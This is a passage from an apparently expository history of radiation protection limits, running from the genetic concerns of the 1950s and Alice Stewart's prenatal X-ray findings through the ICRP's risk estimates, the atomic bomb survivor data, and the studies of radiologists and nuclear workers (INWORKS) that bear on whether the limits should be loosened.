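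Calabrese's criticism of the Nobel lecture has merit, because a scientist who has just read a contrary result should not tell an audience that the evidence leaves no escape. But one unpublished experiment did not refute the earlier work, and it was reasonable to want the experiment repeated. Stern's laboratory repeated it, and in 1949 Delta Uphoff and Stern reported that mutations rose in proportion to dose even at low dose rates. Calabrese disputes that conclusion because some of the unirradiated flies in the new experiments had unusually few mutations, which would exaggerate the effect of radiation.

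Calabrese's two charges, even if correct, affect only part of the history of the limits. Muller and Stern both sat on the subcommittee that made the first cut, and their views helped end the use of the term "tolerance dose". But the subcommittee said that genetic damage to the population was not the limiting factor for workers' doses. The first cut, to 0.3 R a week, therefore did not depend on the fly experiments, but the second depended on them much more.

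### The second cut: 5(N − 18)

The Academy's allowance of 50 R per decade works out to 5 R a year. By 1958 the NCRP and the ICRP had both turned this into a limit on the total dose a worker could accumulate by a given age:

maximum total dose in rem = 5 × (*N* − 18)

Here *N* is the worker's age in years, so the allowance is zero at 18. A worker could have accumulated up to 5 × 12 = 60 rem (600 mSv) by age 30, and 235 rem by 65. Under the old limit of 0.3 R a week, a worker who started at 18 could have accumulated about 180 rem by 30, so the new limit was a third of the old one.

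The formula limited the total more strictly than the dose in any one year. The NCRP also allowed up to 3 rem in any 13 weeks, a figure it kept from the earlier handbook. A 30-year-old who had received only 20 rem had 40 rem of unused allowance, and could receive 12 rem in the next year without breaking either rule. A worker of the same age who had already received 60 rem could receive only 5 rem that year.

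Cancer was becoming a second reason for the cut. By the early 1950s, a few years into the long-term study of the bomb survivors, doctors had found more leukemia among them than expected. In May 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis compared the survivors with radiologists, patients who had received X-ray treatment for a spinal disease, and children who had received radiation to the thymus gland. He argued in *Science* that leukemia risk rose in a straight line with dose in all four groups, with roughly two extra cases a year for every million people exposed to 1 rem.

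By Lewis's linear estimate, 60 rem would add about 120 leukemias a year per million workers, and 180 rem about 360. The estimate was uncertain because most of the cases had occurred at high doses. Austin Brues of Argonne National Laboratory replied in the same journal in 1958 that the evidence was also compatible with a threshold.

### The first limits for the public

The 1954 handbook had already recommended that people under 18 who lived or spent time near radiation sources receive no more than a tenth of a worker's dose, or about 1.5 R a year to the blood-forming organs. The committee did not want anyone who later took a job with radiation to have used up part of the safety margin in childhood.

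Concern about inherited mutations led the NCRP and ICRP to extend the limits to everyone. In 1958 the NCRP recommended no more than 0.5 rem a year for members of the public, a tenth of the new average limit for workers. The ICRP limited the average genetic dose to a whole population to 5 rem over 30 years, or about 0.17 rem a year, apart from natural radiation and medical care. In 1960 the Federal Radiation Council, a new body that advised the US president, adopted both annual figures, 0.5 rem for an individual and 0.17 for the population average. It assumed that if the average stayed below 0.17, few people would receive more than three times as much.

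All of these figures excluded patients' medical X-rays, so doctors could give a pregnant woman as many X-rays as they thought useful.

### Alice Stewart and X-rays in pregnancy

Pregnant workers had no special protection either. The 1954 handbook described embryos as very sensitive to radiation but called a lower limit for pregnant women unnecessary. The committee calculated that a fetus could receive 11.7 R over nine months under the ordinary limit. That is about 117 mSv, more than a hundred times what the modern limit allows after a worker declares her pregnancy. The committee was thinking mainly of malformations, which animal experiments had produced at much higher doses.

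Alice Stewart, a doctor at Oxford, was looking for the causes of childhood leukemia, which was becoming more common in Britain. She and her colleagues identified children in England and Wales who had died of leukemia or another cancer before their tenth birthday between 1953 and 1955. They matched each one with a living child of the same age and sex from the same area. Doctors from local health departments then interviewed both mothers about illnesses, X-rays and other events before and after the birth.

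Stewart published early results in *The Lancet* in September 1956. Among 547 children who had died, 85 had mothers who reported an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 45 of the 547 living children. The full survey appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in June 1958:

| | Children who died of cancer | Living children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the survey | 1,299 | 1,299 |
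| Mother had an abdominal X-ray while pregnant | 178 | 93 |
| Percentage | 13.7 | 7.2 |

If the mothers remembered accurately and the two groups were otherwise alike, an X-ray before birth roughly doubled a child's risk of dying of cancer before age ten. The risk to any one child was still small, because childhood cancer is rare. But later estimates put the typical dose to the fetus at around 10 mSv, less than a tenth of what the American limit allowed for a pregnant worker's fetus.

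Many doctors and radiologists did not believe the result. Their best objection was that a mother whose child had died would search her memory for a cause, while the mother of a healthy child might forget an X-ray from years before. Doctors might also have X-rayed difficult pregnancies more often, and whatever made those pregnancies difficult might have caused the cancer.

In 1960 William Court Brown, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill tested the finding using hospital records instead of mothers' memories. They identified 39,166 children whose mothers had had abdominal X-rays while pregnant. Nine of the children had died of leukemia, compared with about 10.5 expected if the X-rays had no effect. This was good evidence against a doubling of leukemia risk, which would produce nine or fewer deaths only about 3 times in 1,000. It was much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because a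 40 percent increase in risk would produce nine or fewer deaths about 8 times in 100.

Two years later, Brian MacMahon of Harvard published a study based on more than 700,000 births in the northeastern United States. He also identified which mothers had been X-rayed from hospital records, which were made before anyone knew which children would fall ill. Cancer deaths were about 40 percent more common among the children whose mothers had been X-rayed.

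## 1960 to 2012: from a safe dose to an accepted risk

MacMahon's study suggested that X-rays during pregnancy could cause cancer in the child, but it did not show what small doses did to adults at work. In the early 1960s, experts still disagreed about whether any dose was safe. In 1965 the ICRP decided to assume that no dose was safe, though it did not claim to know this. Its limit for workers stayed at 50 mSv a year until 1990, while its estimate of the risk at that limit rose about tenfold.

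### A straight line that might be wrong

In 1958 a United Nations scientific committee estimated the risk of leukemia both with and without a threshold, and considered the two approaches equally valid. The Institute of Medicine reports that a US National Academy of Sciences committee, whose members studied disease rather than heredity, objected the next year. They thought the experimental evidence favored a curved relationship between dose and risk over a straight line, and so presumably a threshold. In 1960 the Federal Radiation Council took a middle position, treating the straight line as an upper limit on the risk at low doses. The United Nations committee took much the same view in 1962 and 1964.

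The ICRP adopted the linear no-threshold model in recommendations approved in 1965 and published in 1966. It saw no practical alternative to assuming that risk rose in proportion to dose and that doses added up over a lifetime. It acknowledged that both assumptions might be wrong, but thought they were unlikely to lead it to underestimate the risk.

The straight line also made radiation protection much easier to administer. Each millisievert adds the same risk, so an employer can add up a worker's doses regardless of when the worker received them. Natural radiation and medical X-rays do not change the risk added by the job, so the limits can exclude them. If there were a threshold, a worker who had already received a large medical dose might exceed it after only a small dose at work.

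The drawback was that no dose counted as wholly "safe" any more, as *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, a summary of the commission's position, notes. Unless people gave up X-rays and nuclear power, someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Biologists could estimate the number of deaths at a given dose, but they could not use biology to decide how many were too many.

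The victims would also be hard to identify, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer. The National Academies explained that researchers can therefore detect the effect only statistically, and cannot say for certain that radiation caused a particular person's illness.

### The first estimate

The first risk figures appeared in the ICRP's *The evaluation of risks from radiation* (1966). It estimated that if a million people each received 1 rad, about 20 would develop leukemia. The ICRP assumed that all other fatal cancers together would add about the same number. For X-rays, 1 rad is 10 mSv, so 40 deaths per million is a risk of 0.4 percent per sievert.

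By this estimate, a worker who received 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would have had slightly less than a 1 percent chance of dying from the radiation. The commission's 50 mSv limit came from the 1950s concerns about genetic effects, not from this estimate, which was made later.

The leukemia figure held up fairly well, and the ICRP was still using it in 1977, but the assumed risk of other cancers was much too low. Researchers had seen roughly equal numbers of the two partly because they had followed the atomic bomb survivors for less than 20 years, which was long enough for most of the leukemias to appear but not most of the other cancers.

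### The three principles of 1977

In January 1977 the ICRP adopted new recommendations, known as Publication 26, with three rules:

- Justification: nobody should introduce a practice involving radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- ALARA: employers should keep all doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- Limits: no individual's dose should exceed the limit, even if the practice benefits society as a whole.

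The third rule is needed because the people who receive the radiation are often not the people who benefit. A cost-benefit calculation might favor giving a few workers very large doses to save everyone else money.

The idea behind ALARA is older than the name. The Institute of Medicine credits it to Edward Lewis, the geneticist who had argued in 1957 for a linear relation between dose and risk, and cites his testimony to Congress. But the American handbook of 1954 had already recommended the lowest practicable doses. The ICRP's wording changed from "lowest possible" in the mid-1950s to "as low as practicable" in 1958, "readily achievable" in 1965 and "reasonably achievable" in 1973. In its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), the ICRP admitted that into the 1950s people noted this advice but seldom consciously applied it, and tended to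 regard staying within the limit as good enough.

According to the Institute of Medicine, the Atomic Energy Commission brought the idea into federal regulations in 1972. The Institute says that ALARA implies there is no threshold. This slightly overstates the case, because an employer who is unsure whether a threshold exists also has reason to avoid unnecessary doses.

In 1977 the ICRP turned ALARA into a calculation. It measured the total dose to a group, *S*, by adding up everyone's individual doses. If *X* is the cost of protection and *Y* is the cost of the harm from radiation, the best level of protection is the one at which

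d*X*/d*S* = −d*Y*/d*S*

At this point, the cost of removing a little more dose equals the value of the harm avoided. Suppose a hospital decides that avoiding one sievert of total dose is worth $100,000. A lead screen that costs $10,000 and saves its staff a total of 0.5 sieverts is worth $50,000, so the hospital should buy it. A second $10,000 screen that saves only 0.05 sieverts is worth $5,000, so the hospital should not buy it. Choosing the $100,000 figure is the hard part, and the ICRP acknowledged that it required a value judgment.

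### Comparing radiation with safe industries

The 1977 recommendations kept the worker limit at 50 mSv a year but dropped the age formula, 5(*N* − 18), which had let some workers receive 120 mSv in one year. They also gave the limit a new justification, and the preface to the Japanese translation remarks that the meaning of the unchanged number had changed greatly.

Edward Pochin, a British doctor who had chaired the ICRP in the 1960s, argued in *The Importance of Radiation Risk Assessment*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, that any numerical limit had to be based on a numerical estimate of risk. In 1977 the ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1 percent per sievert, averaged over both sexes and all ages. It then compared radiation work with industries that had good safety records, where accidents and occupational disease killed no more than one worker in 10,000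 a year.

| Dose in a year | Estimated deaths from that year's dose |
| --- | --- |
| 5 mSv, a typical average for radiation workers | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50 mSv, the limit | 1 in 2,000 |

The average radiation worker therefore faced less risk than the ICRP's benchmark, but a worker at the limit faced five times the benchmark risk. The ICRP replied that safe industries also had some unusually dangerous jobs, and that few radiation workers received the maximum year after year. It added that a fatal accident shortened a worker's life by about 30 years on average, while a fatal radiation cancer shortened it by about 10. If a large share of the workers at some plant stayed near the limit, the employer would need a careful cost-benefit analysis to justify their doses.

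These were reasonable points, but they meant the limit depended on employers keeping most doses far below it. The ICRP said its limits "should not be regarded as a dividing line between safety and danger". A dose slightly over the limit was mainly a sign that the employer had lost control of its workers' exposure.

The comparison also depended heavily on the 1 percent figure. Deaths in other industries had been counted, while radiation deaths were estimated by extrapolating in a straight line from high doses. If the true figure was 4 percent, the average radiation worker faced a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the benchmark.

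The ICRP thought the public would accept a risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, roughly what they accepted from public transport. At 1 percent per sievert, 1 mSv a year would carry a risk of one in 100,000. The commission still kept the public limit at 5 mSv, because it expected even the most exposed people would seldom receive that much for long. It made 1 mSv the main limit in 1985.

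The 1977 recommendations also introduced a way to add up the risks from doses to different organs, which was the start of the "effective dose" used today. Previously, employers had judged a worker's dose only by the limit for the most vulnerable organ. The ICRP put the risk of fatal lung cancer at 0.2 percent per sievert and the total for all cancers and hereditary harm at 1.65 percent per sievert, so the lungs' share was 0.12. A dose of 100 mSv to the lungs alone therefore counted as 12 mSv to the whole body.

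The ICRP thought it unlikely that anyone had overlooked a major hazard at the recommended levels, because researchers had followed heavily exposed people for up to 30 years, but that turned out to be too short to judge the risk of cancer.

### The atomic bomb survivors

Most of the evidence for these risk figures came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American and Japanese researchers used Japan's 1950 census to find survivors, and began following about 120,000 people in the Life Span Study. About 94,000 had been in one of the two cities when the bombs exploded, and the rest had been elsewhere. The researchers have tracked deaths through Japan's family registers, which record a death anywhere in the country.

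The study has several advantages over the earlier surveys. The group is very large and includes children, women and old people as well as working-age men. Their doses range from almost nothing to several sieverts, so researchers can compare survivors with one another instead of with another population. Researchers have also followed the group for most of its members' lives.

The survivor study also has weaknesses. It began five years after the bombs, so it missed the earliest leukemias. Alice Stewart, who had studied X-rays in pregnancy, argued that people who lived through the burns, infections and hunger of those years were unusually tough, so data from them might understate the risk to everyone else. The survivors also received their doses in an instant, while workers receive theirs over decades.

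Leukemia stood out early because it is rare. In 1996 Donald Pierce and his colleagues published an analysis of deaths between 1950 and 1990 among 86,572 survivors with dose estimates:

| | Leukemia | Other cancers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 249 | 7,578 |
| Deaths attributed to radiation | about 87 | about 334 |
| Share attributed to radiation | 35 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of the radiation deaths that came in the last five years | about 3 percent | about 25 percent |

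Radiation caused nearly four times as many deaths from other cancers as from leukemia, but the deaths from other cancers were much harder to detect because thousands of them would have occurred anyway. The extra leukemias peaked within about ten years of the bombs and then declined, while deaths from other cancers were still rising 45 years afterwards.

The likely reason is that radiation multiplies the cancer risk a person already has at each age. Suppose a dose at age 20 raises someone's risk of a fatal tumor by half for the rest of their life. At 35 that adds very little risk, because few people die of cancer at that age. At 70 the ordinary risk is tens of times higher, so the same proportional increase causes tens of times as many deaths.

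The ICRP's 1977 estimate had instead relied on the assumption that a given dose adds a roughly constant number of cancers each year after the latency period. While the survivors were fairly young, the two assumptions fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts for old age. As the survivors aged, the data on deaths increasingly supported the assumption that radiation multiplies the background cancer rate.

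### Reconstructing the doses

Nobody in Hiroshima or Nagasaki was wearing a dosimeter, so researchers had to calculate each person's dose. They estimated how much radiation each bomb released, how much of it reached a given distance through the air, how much the surrounding buildings stopped, and how much reached each organ. Interviewers asked tens of thousands of survivors where they were and which way they were facing when the bomb exploded, and drew plans of the houses.

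The radiation from the Hiroshima bomb was especially uncertain, because nobody ever exploded another bomb of that design. In 1962 American scientists hung an unshielded reactor from a tower about 1,500 feet tall in the Nevada desert and measured the radiation around it, including inside copies of Japanese houses. The 1965 dose estimates relied partly on this experiment.

In the early 1980s, physicists who recalculated the bombs' output by computer found large errors. A joint American and Japanese team replaced the old system in 1986. Its main changes were these:

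- Neutron doses in Hiroshima fell to roughly a tenth of the earlier estimates. The bomb's thick steel case had absorbed or slowed more neutrons than expected, and so had the humid summer air, which contained much more water than the air in Nevada.
- Gamma doses in the open rose somewhat in Hiroshima and fell slightly in Nagasaki.
- Houses turned out to give much better protection. The old system assumed that about 90 percent of the gamma rays got through a typical house, but the new figure was about half.

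The team could check the gamma doses because quartz in bricks and roof tiles stores energy from radiation and releases it as light when heated.

For a survivor who had been indoors where the outdoor gamma dose was 1 sievert, the estimated dose fell from 0.9 sieverts to about 0.5. The number of cancers had not changed, so the estimated risk per sievert rose. The neutron revision also raised it. Researchers had attributed some of the cancer in Hiroshima to neutrons, but the revision removed most of the neutrons from the estimates, so they had to attribute that cancer to gamma rays instead.

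The new dose estimates, the longer follow-up and the switch to a model in which radiation multiplies a person's baseline cancer risk all raised the risk estimates. The Institute of Medicine reports that in 1990 an Academy committee put the risk three times higher than before for solid tumors and four times higher for leukemia.

### From a flash to a working lifetime

The ICRP still had to convert the risk from a single large dose into the risk from many small ones. Its 1977 recommendations describe the usual result of laboratory experiments with a formula:

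*E* = *aD* + *bD*²

Here *E* is the effect and *D* is the dose. At small doses the squared term is negligible, so the formula gives nearly a straight line. The curve bends upwards at large doses, where the squared term dominates.

If the two terms are equal at a dose of 1 gray (1 sievert for X-rays), the effect at that dose is 2*a*. A straight line from zero to that point has a slope of 2*a*, but the real slope at very low doses is only *a*, so the line gives twice the real risk there. Researchers who had only high-dose data would need to halve their estimate of the low-dose risk. At a dose of 0.01 gray, the squared term adds only 1 percent to the effect, so the effect of small doses is still almost exactly proportional to dose.

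The factor of two was partly a judgment, since experiments gave a range of values and the ICRP had little human evidence to choose between them. Later studies of nuclear workers have cast doubt on whether any such reduction is justified. In 1990 the survivors' data implied a risk of about 8 percent per sievert for working-age adults, which the ICRP halved to 4 percent. It used 5 percent for the whole population because that includes children, who are more sensitive.

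The table gives the ICRP's successive estimates of fatal cancers if a million people each received 10 mSv.

| | 1966 | 1977 | 1990, workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leukemia | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All other cancers | 20 | about 80 | 360 |
| Total | 40 | about 100 | 400 |
| Percent per sievert | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |

Cancers other than leukemia account for about 94 percent of the rise. In 24 years they went from being as numerous as leukemias to nine times as numerous.

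### The 1990 limits

The new estimates changed the risk implied by the old limit. Over 47 years of work, from age 18 to 65, 50 mSv a year adds up to 2.35 sieverts, and 20 mSv a year to 0.94.

| Dose every year for 47 years | Risk of fatal cancer at 1 percent per sievert (1977) | At 4 percent per sievert (1990) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 mSv | 2.4 percent | 9.4 percent |
| 20 mSv | 0.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

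The figures in both columns are slightly rough. The ICRP's 1977 estimates for individual organs add up to 1.25 percent per sievert rather than 1, which would put the old risk at the limit nearer 3 percent. In 1990 the commission also allowed for workers who would die of something else before a radiation cancer could develop. That lowered the estimated risk to 8.6 percent for 50 mSv a year and 3.6 percent for 20.

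In 1987 the ICRP reviewed the early results and left the limit unchanged until it could study them fully. That same year, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised employers to keep average doses below 15 mSv. The ICRP's delay had some justification, because it believed that frequent changes to its advice would only cause confusion, and because most workers' doses were already far below 50 mSv.

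In November 1990 the ICRP cut the limit to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. It aimed to keep a worker's total dose over a full career below about 1 sievert. It had considered a worker's chance of dying from radiation in any given year, how much life the average worker would lose, and at what point those risks became unacceptable. It described a dose just below the limit as barely tolerable rather than safe.

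The cut left workers at the limit with a higher estimated risk than the ICRP had accepted in 1977, because it reduced the dose by a factor of 2.5 while the estimated risk per sievert had risen by a factor of 4. The new limit allowed an estimated lifetime risk of about 4 percent, whereas the commission had believed that the old one allowed 2 or 3 percent. Someone who spent 47 years in a safe industry, at one death per 10,000 workers a year, would have a risk of about 0.5 percent. The ICRP stopped using the comparison with safe industries as its main argument, which would have been hard to defend for a worker at the limit.

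No discovery of injured workers prompted the change. In its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP said that there was little direct evidence of harm at or below the limits, so predicting it took a good deal of scientific judgment. The ICRP aimed for estimates that were unlikely to be too low, but it did not use the most pessimistic reading of the data.

Most countries adopted 20 mSv, but the United States kept 50. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, issued new rules in 1991 that still relied largely on the ICRP's 1977 system. In 1993 the NCRP also recommended keeping 50 mSv for a single year, but added a lifetime total of 10 mSv for each year of the worker's age. Under that recommendation, a worker of 65 could have received at most 650 mSv, compared with 2,350 mSv under the federal limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not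 adopt the lifetime total, and relied on ALARA to keep actual doses well below the limit.

### Smaller genetic risks, the same limits

The ICRP's next general recommendations, in 2007, left the limits for workers and the public unchanged. Its estimate of adults' cancer risk had barely changed, at 4.1 percent per sievert, although the new figure also gave some weight to nonfatal cancers.

The ICRP lowered its estimate of severe hereditary effects for workers from 0.8 percent per sievert in 1990 to 0.1 percent in 2007. Researchers had still found no such effects in the children of atomic bomb survivors, and the commission now counted harm over two generations instead of all future ones. It also cut the weight of the reproductive organs in the effective dose from 0.20 to 0.08. Fear of inherited mutations had been the main reason for the 50 mSv limit in the 1950s, but by 2007 nearly all the estimated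 harm came from cancer, which supported a lower limit.

The linear model remained in dispute. In 2005, the French academies of medicine and of sciences argued that it overestimates the danger because radiation below a certain dose does not cause cancer. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, their grounds included the lack of extra cancers in parts of India and China with high natural radiation and evidence that cells defend themselves against low doses. The ICRP kept the linear model as a practical assumption for managing risk. The lack of extra cancers in high-radiation areas is weak evidence for a threshold, because the linear model predicts only a small increase there.

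### The lens of the eye

The limits for cataracts did not depend on that dispute, because everyone accepted that cataracts had a threshold. In 1977 the ICRP concluded that a total of 15 sieverts over a working life would not cloud the lens enough to interfere with vision. It divided that total by 50 years to set a limit of 300 mSv a year, which it said would prevent the effect. It halved the limit to 150 mSv in 1980.

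The estimate of 15 sieverts was far too high. Studies of atomic bomb survivors, workers who cleaned up after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, and doctors who operate using live X-ray images all found cloudy lenses at much lower doses. Earlier researchers had often ended their studies too soon, since a smaller dose takes longer to cloud the lens. In April 2011 the ICRP lowered its estimate of the threshold to 0.5 grays, which for X-rays is 0.5 sieverts, or one-thirtieth of the 1977 figure. It published the full evidence in 2012.

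At 150 mSv a year, a worker would pass the new threshold of 0.5 sieverts in less than three and a half years. The commission cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with a maximum of 50 mSv in any one year. Even at 20 mSv a year, a worker would reach the threshold after 25 years, so the new limit does not guarantee that a worker stays below it for a whole career.

The new threshold is also uncertain. Ordinary aging causes so many cataracts that researchers have trouble isolating the extra 1 percent that defines the threshold. They also disagree about how often slight clouding progresses far enough to impair vision, and about whether slow exposure does as much damage as a single dose. In 2016 the NCRP recommended a limit of 50 milligrays a year for the lens, two and a half times the ICRP's average annual limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its limit of 150 mSv.

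## 1980 to 2026: were the old limits harmful, and should today's be loosened?

Lauriston Taylor, who had proposed the American limit of 0.1 R a day, claimed that radiation had not identifiably injured anyone who worked within the limits of 1934. He made this claim in *Some Nonscientific Influences on Radiation Protection Standards and Practice* (Taylor, 1980), a lecture to radiation protection specialists in Jerusalem. He rejected the view that the repeated cuts were a series of corrections, each made because a committee had discovered that the previous limit let workers come to harm.

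### What "identifiably" allows

Taylor was probably right about burns. The limit was far below the dose that reddens skin, so anyone who was burned had almost certainly exceeded it.

For cancer, Taylor's claim is nearly impossible to disprove. To identify an injured worker, someone would have to show that the worker had stayed within the limit, and few workers of the 1930s had any record of their doses. They would also have to show that radiation had caused the cancer, which looks like any other. Suppose 10,000 people work within a limit, 2,000 of them would have died of cancer anyway, and radiation adds 200 deaths. The extra deaths would show up only in a comparison of death rates. No doctor could identify any of the 200 people, so Taylor's claim would still be true.

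Taylor gave most of the reasons himself. He told the same audience that practically any effect of radiation can have other causes, and that low doses may take three to five decades to show their effects. He said that detecting the effects of a few rads a year would take millions of subjects. Someone who started work in 1934 and fell ill 45 years later would have fallen ill in 1979, only a year before Taylor spoke. Nobody could have identified the victims even if there were any. Taylor still treated the lack of identified victims as evidence that there were none, and called injuries at very low doses "figments of the imagination".

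But he said in the lecture that he did not want looser limits. He considered the linear model untested but probably cautious. He was objecting to people who announced how many deaths a tiny average dose would cause, a practice the ICRP also discourages.

### What happened to the radiologists

Radiologists are a good group to search for radiation deaths that nobody could identify individually, because they worked with X-rays for decades and researchers can compare them with other doctors, who have similar incomes and education.

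The longest study, *Mortality of British radiologists* (2005), followed 2,698 men until January 1, 1997. The researchers lost track of only 27. By the end, 1,198 had died, 228 of them from cancer. The researchers grouped the men by when they took up radiology, in periods that roughly match changes in the rules.

| Started work | Rules at the time | Cancer deaths compared with other doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
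| Before 1921 | Advice from the profession | More |
| 1921 to 1934 | Rules on shielding and hours, mostly without a dose limit | More |
| 1935 to 1954 | 0.2 R a day, then 0.3 R a week from 1950 | More |
| 1955 to 1977 | 0.3 R a week, then an average of 5 rem a year | Fewer |

The excess took a long time to appear. According to *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001), cancer deaths among everyone who registered with a radiological society after 1920 were only 4 percent above the number expected for doctors. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 11 percent below to 21 percent above, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the risk rose with time since registration. Among men who had registered more than 40 years earlier, cancer deaths were 41 percent above the expected number, with an interval from 3 to 90 percent. The researchers thought this was probably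 a late effect of radiation on men who registered between 1921 and 1954. They found no increase among those who registered later.

A man who registered in 1935 had been registered for 40 years in 1975. When Taylor gave his lecture, the clearest evidence that the old working conditions were harmful was only beginning to accumulate.

A 41 percent excess means that about 29 of every 100 cancer deaths in the long-registered group were extra. This suggests that radiation killed some of these men, but it is compatible with Taylor's wording because nobody can tell which deaths were the extra ones. It does not prove that the 1934 limit was too high, because nobody measured most of the men's doses, and some of those who died may have received far more than 0.2 R a day.

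The excess was also smaller than the researchers had predicted from their dose estimates, apparently because lighter smoking had hidden part of the damage. Radiologists had smoked less than other doctors since 1951, and the shortfall was limited to cancers that smoking causes. They died of other cancers at a higher rate than other doctors did. This weakens the use of the smaller excess as evidence that low doses are harmless.

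It probably also explains much of the low death rate among the most recent radiologists. The title of a letter to the *British Journal of Radiology* instead claims that radiation increased British radiologists' longevity (opening reproduced in Probe International's *Correspondence*, 2002). A comparison with other doctors cannot establish that unless it accounts for smoking and other differences in how the two groups lived.

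The American evidence supports the same conclusion but is less complete. AuntMinnie's *radiologists show no radiation related mortality risk* describes an early study of about 6,500 male radiologists that ended in 1974. A review, *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*, reports that cancer deaths in that study were above normal, with leukemia and lymphoma especially common among men who entered the profession between 1920 and 1939. Anyone who started after 1934 had worked for less than 40 years when the study ended, so it would have missed many late cancers.

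The same review describes a study of men the US Army trained as X-ray technologists during the Second World War. The study found no increase in cancer, but it too ended in 1974, before most of the men had reached the ages at which cancer is common.

AuntMinnie's headline is about a later and larger American study by Berrington de González and colleagues. A reassuring result for a whole profession is weak evidence about its first members, because they are a small part of the total and received the highest doses.

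### Workers who wore badges

Nuclear workers provide better evidence about dose, because since the 1940s most have worn badges that record the radiation reaching them. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines those records from France, Britain and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,932 people who had worked in the industry for at least a year. By the end of the study 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues).

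Their doses were small. The average worker accumulated about 18 milligrays over a whole career, or 18 mSv for the gamma rays that made up most of the exposure. Natural radiation delivers that much in less than eight years.

The researchers compared workers who had received different doses but were alike in age, sex, country, year of birth, type of job and length of employment. They then fitted a straight line:

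death rate = ordinary death rate × (1 + *βZ*)

Here *Z* is a worker's total dose in grays, excluding the most recent ten years because a tumor takes time to develop. The slope *β* is the proportional increase in the death rate per gray. For solid cancers it was 0.52, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. A worker with a total of 100 mGy would therefore have a death rate from solid cancer about 5 percent above normal.

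About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so a 5 percent increase adds roughly one percentage point. The ICRP's figures give about half a point for the same dose. Most of the difference comes from the ICRP's assumption that slow exposure does half as much harm per sievert as a sudden dose. INWORKS did not support that assumption. Its slope was somewhat higher than the 0.32 per sievert found among men who survived the atomic bombs as adults, although the two estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible. CNSC's *INWORKS*, from the Canadian nuclear regulator, also describes the two results as comparable.

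At the average dose, the increase is about 1 percent. On that basis, radiation would account for about 250 of the 28,089 solid cancer deaths, too few for anyone to have noticed at any one plant.

The slope varied a good deal between groups of workers:

| Workers included | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 52 percent | 27 to 77 |
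| Total doses up to 100 mGy | 112 percent | 45 to 180 |
| Total doses up to 50 mGy | 138 percent | 20 to 260 |
| Total doses up to 20 mGy | 130 percent | −133 to 406 |
| Hired before 1958 | 20 percent | −7 to 49 |
| Hired in 1958 or later | 122 percent | 74 to 172 |
| Hired in 1965 or later | 144 percent | 65 to 232 |

The third row matters most for the argument over thresholds. Cancer deaths rose with dose even when the researchers counted only doses up to 50 mGy. Below 20 mGy, the data are consistent with a steep rise, no rise or a protective effect. INWORKS therefore makes a threshold of 100 mSv hard to defend but does not rule out one at 10 mSv.

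### Objections to the worker study

The researchers did not know who smoked, so if workers with high doses also smoked more, smoking could account for some of the extra cancer. When Richardson and colleagues left out lung cancer, the slope fell only slightly, to 0.46, which is good evidence that smoking was not the main cause. They also checked deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause. These deaths did not clearly rise with dose, but the check was weak because the confidence interval for the slope, −0.43 to 0.68, included a slope as steep as the one for cancer.

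The figures by date of hiring are harder to explain. The link between dose and cancer was weakest among people hired before 1958, who worked under the higher limits of the time, and their data were compatible with no effect. Their badges were less accurate, which could have distorted the slope. Some of them had also taken radioactive material into their bodies, and the badges did not measure that dose. The slope was 0.82 among the 84 percent of workers whom employers had never flagged or monitored for such contamination, and 0.21 among the rest.

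Richardson and colleagues doubted that bad measurements explained everything, because the curve also flattened at high doses among more recent workers. The reason is still unknown, so a critic can fairly object that one straight line does not describe all the workers well. But this does not make low doses look safer, because the slope was steeper at low doses and among the workers with the best records.

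Other studies of workers have mostly found smaller effects. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years. They estimated that deaths from cancers other than leukemia increased by 28 percent per sievert, with an interval from 6 to 53 percent. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so the study is not independent evidence. An analysis of American nuclear workers, some of whom are also in INWORKS, found an increase of 19 percent per gray, with an interval that included zero (cited by Richardson and colleagues). At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, the increase per gray was a quarter to a third of the INWORKS figure, but many of the doses were high and badly recorded.

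The American Million Person Study also aims to follow enough people, about a million radiation workers and military veterans, to measure small risks. Richardson and colleagues list it with INWORKS and Mayak as an important source for future protection standards.

None of these studies can show exactly what happened to people who kept to the 1934 limit. A worker who received 500 mSv a year would have passed the average INWORKS career dose in two weeks. If the risk at such doses is anywhere near modern estimates, the old limit would have been dangerous for anyone who received that much every year for decades. Most workers probably received much less, so the limit may have harmed few people.

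### Earlier attempts to change the American rules

While these results were coming in, the United States was considering both tightening and loosening its limits. In 2012 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed developing a case for cutting its worker limit of 50 mSv a year, and the commissioners refused. They allowed work on updating the methods of calculating dose, but the NRC abandoned that work too in 2016. Most of the comments it received were unfavorable, largely because people doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost.

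Three petitioners wanted the opposite. In February 2015 they asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, and they also sought these changes:

- The limit for workers would double to 100 mSv a year.
- The limit for the public would rise from 1 mSv to the same 100 mSv.
- Pregnant women and children would lose their lower limits.
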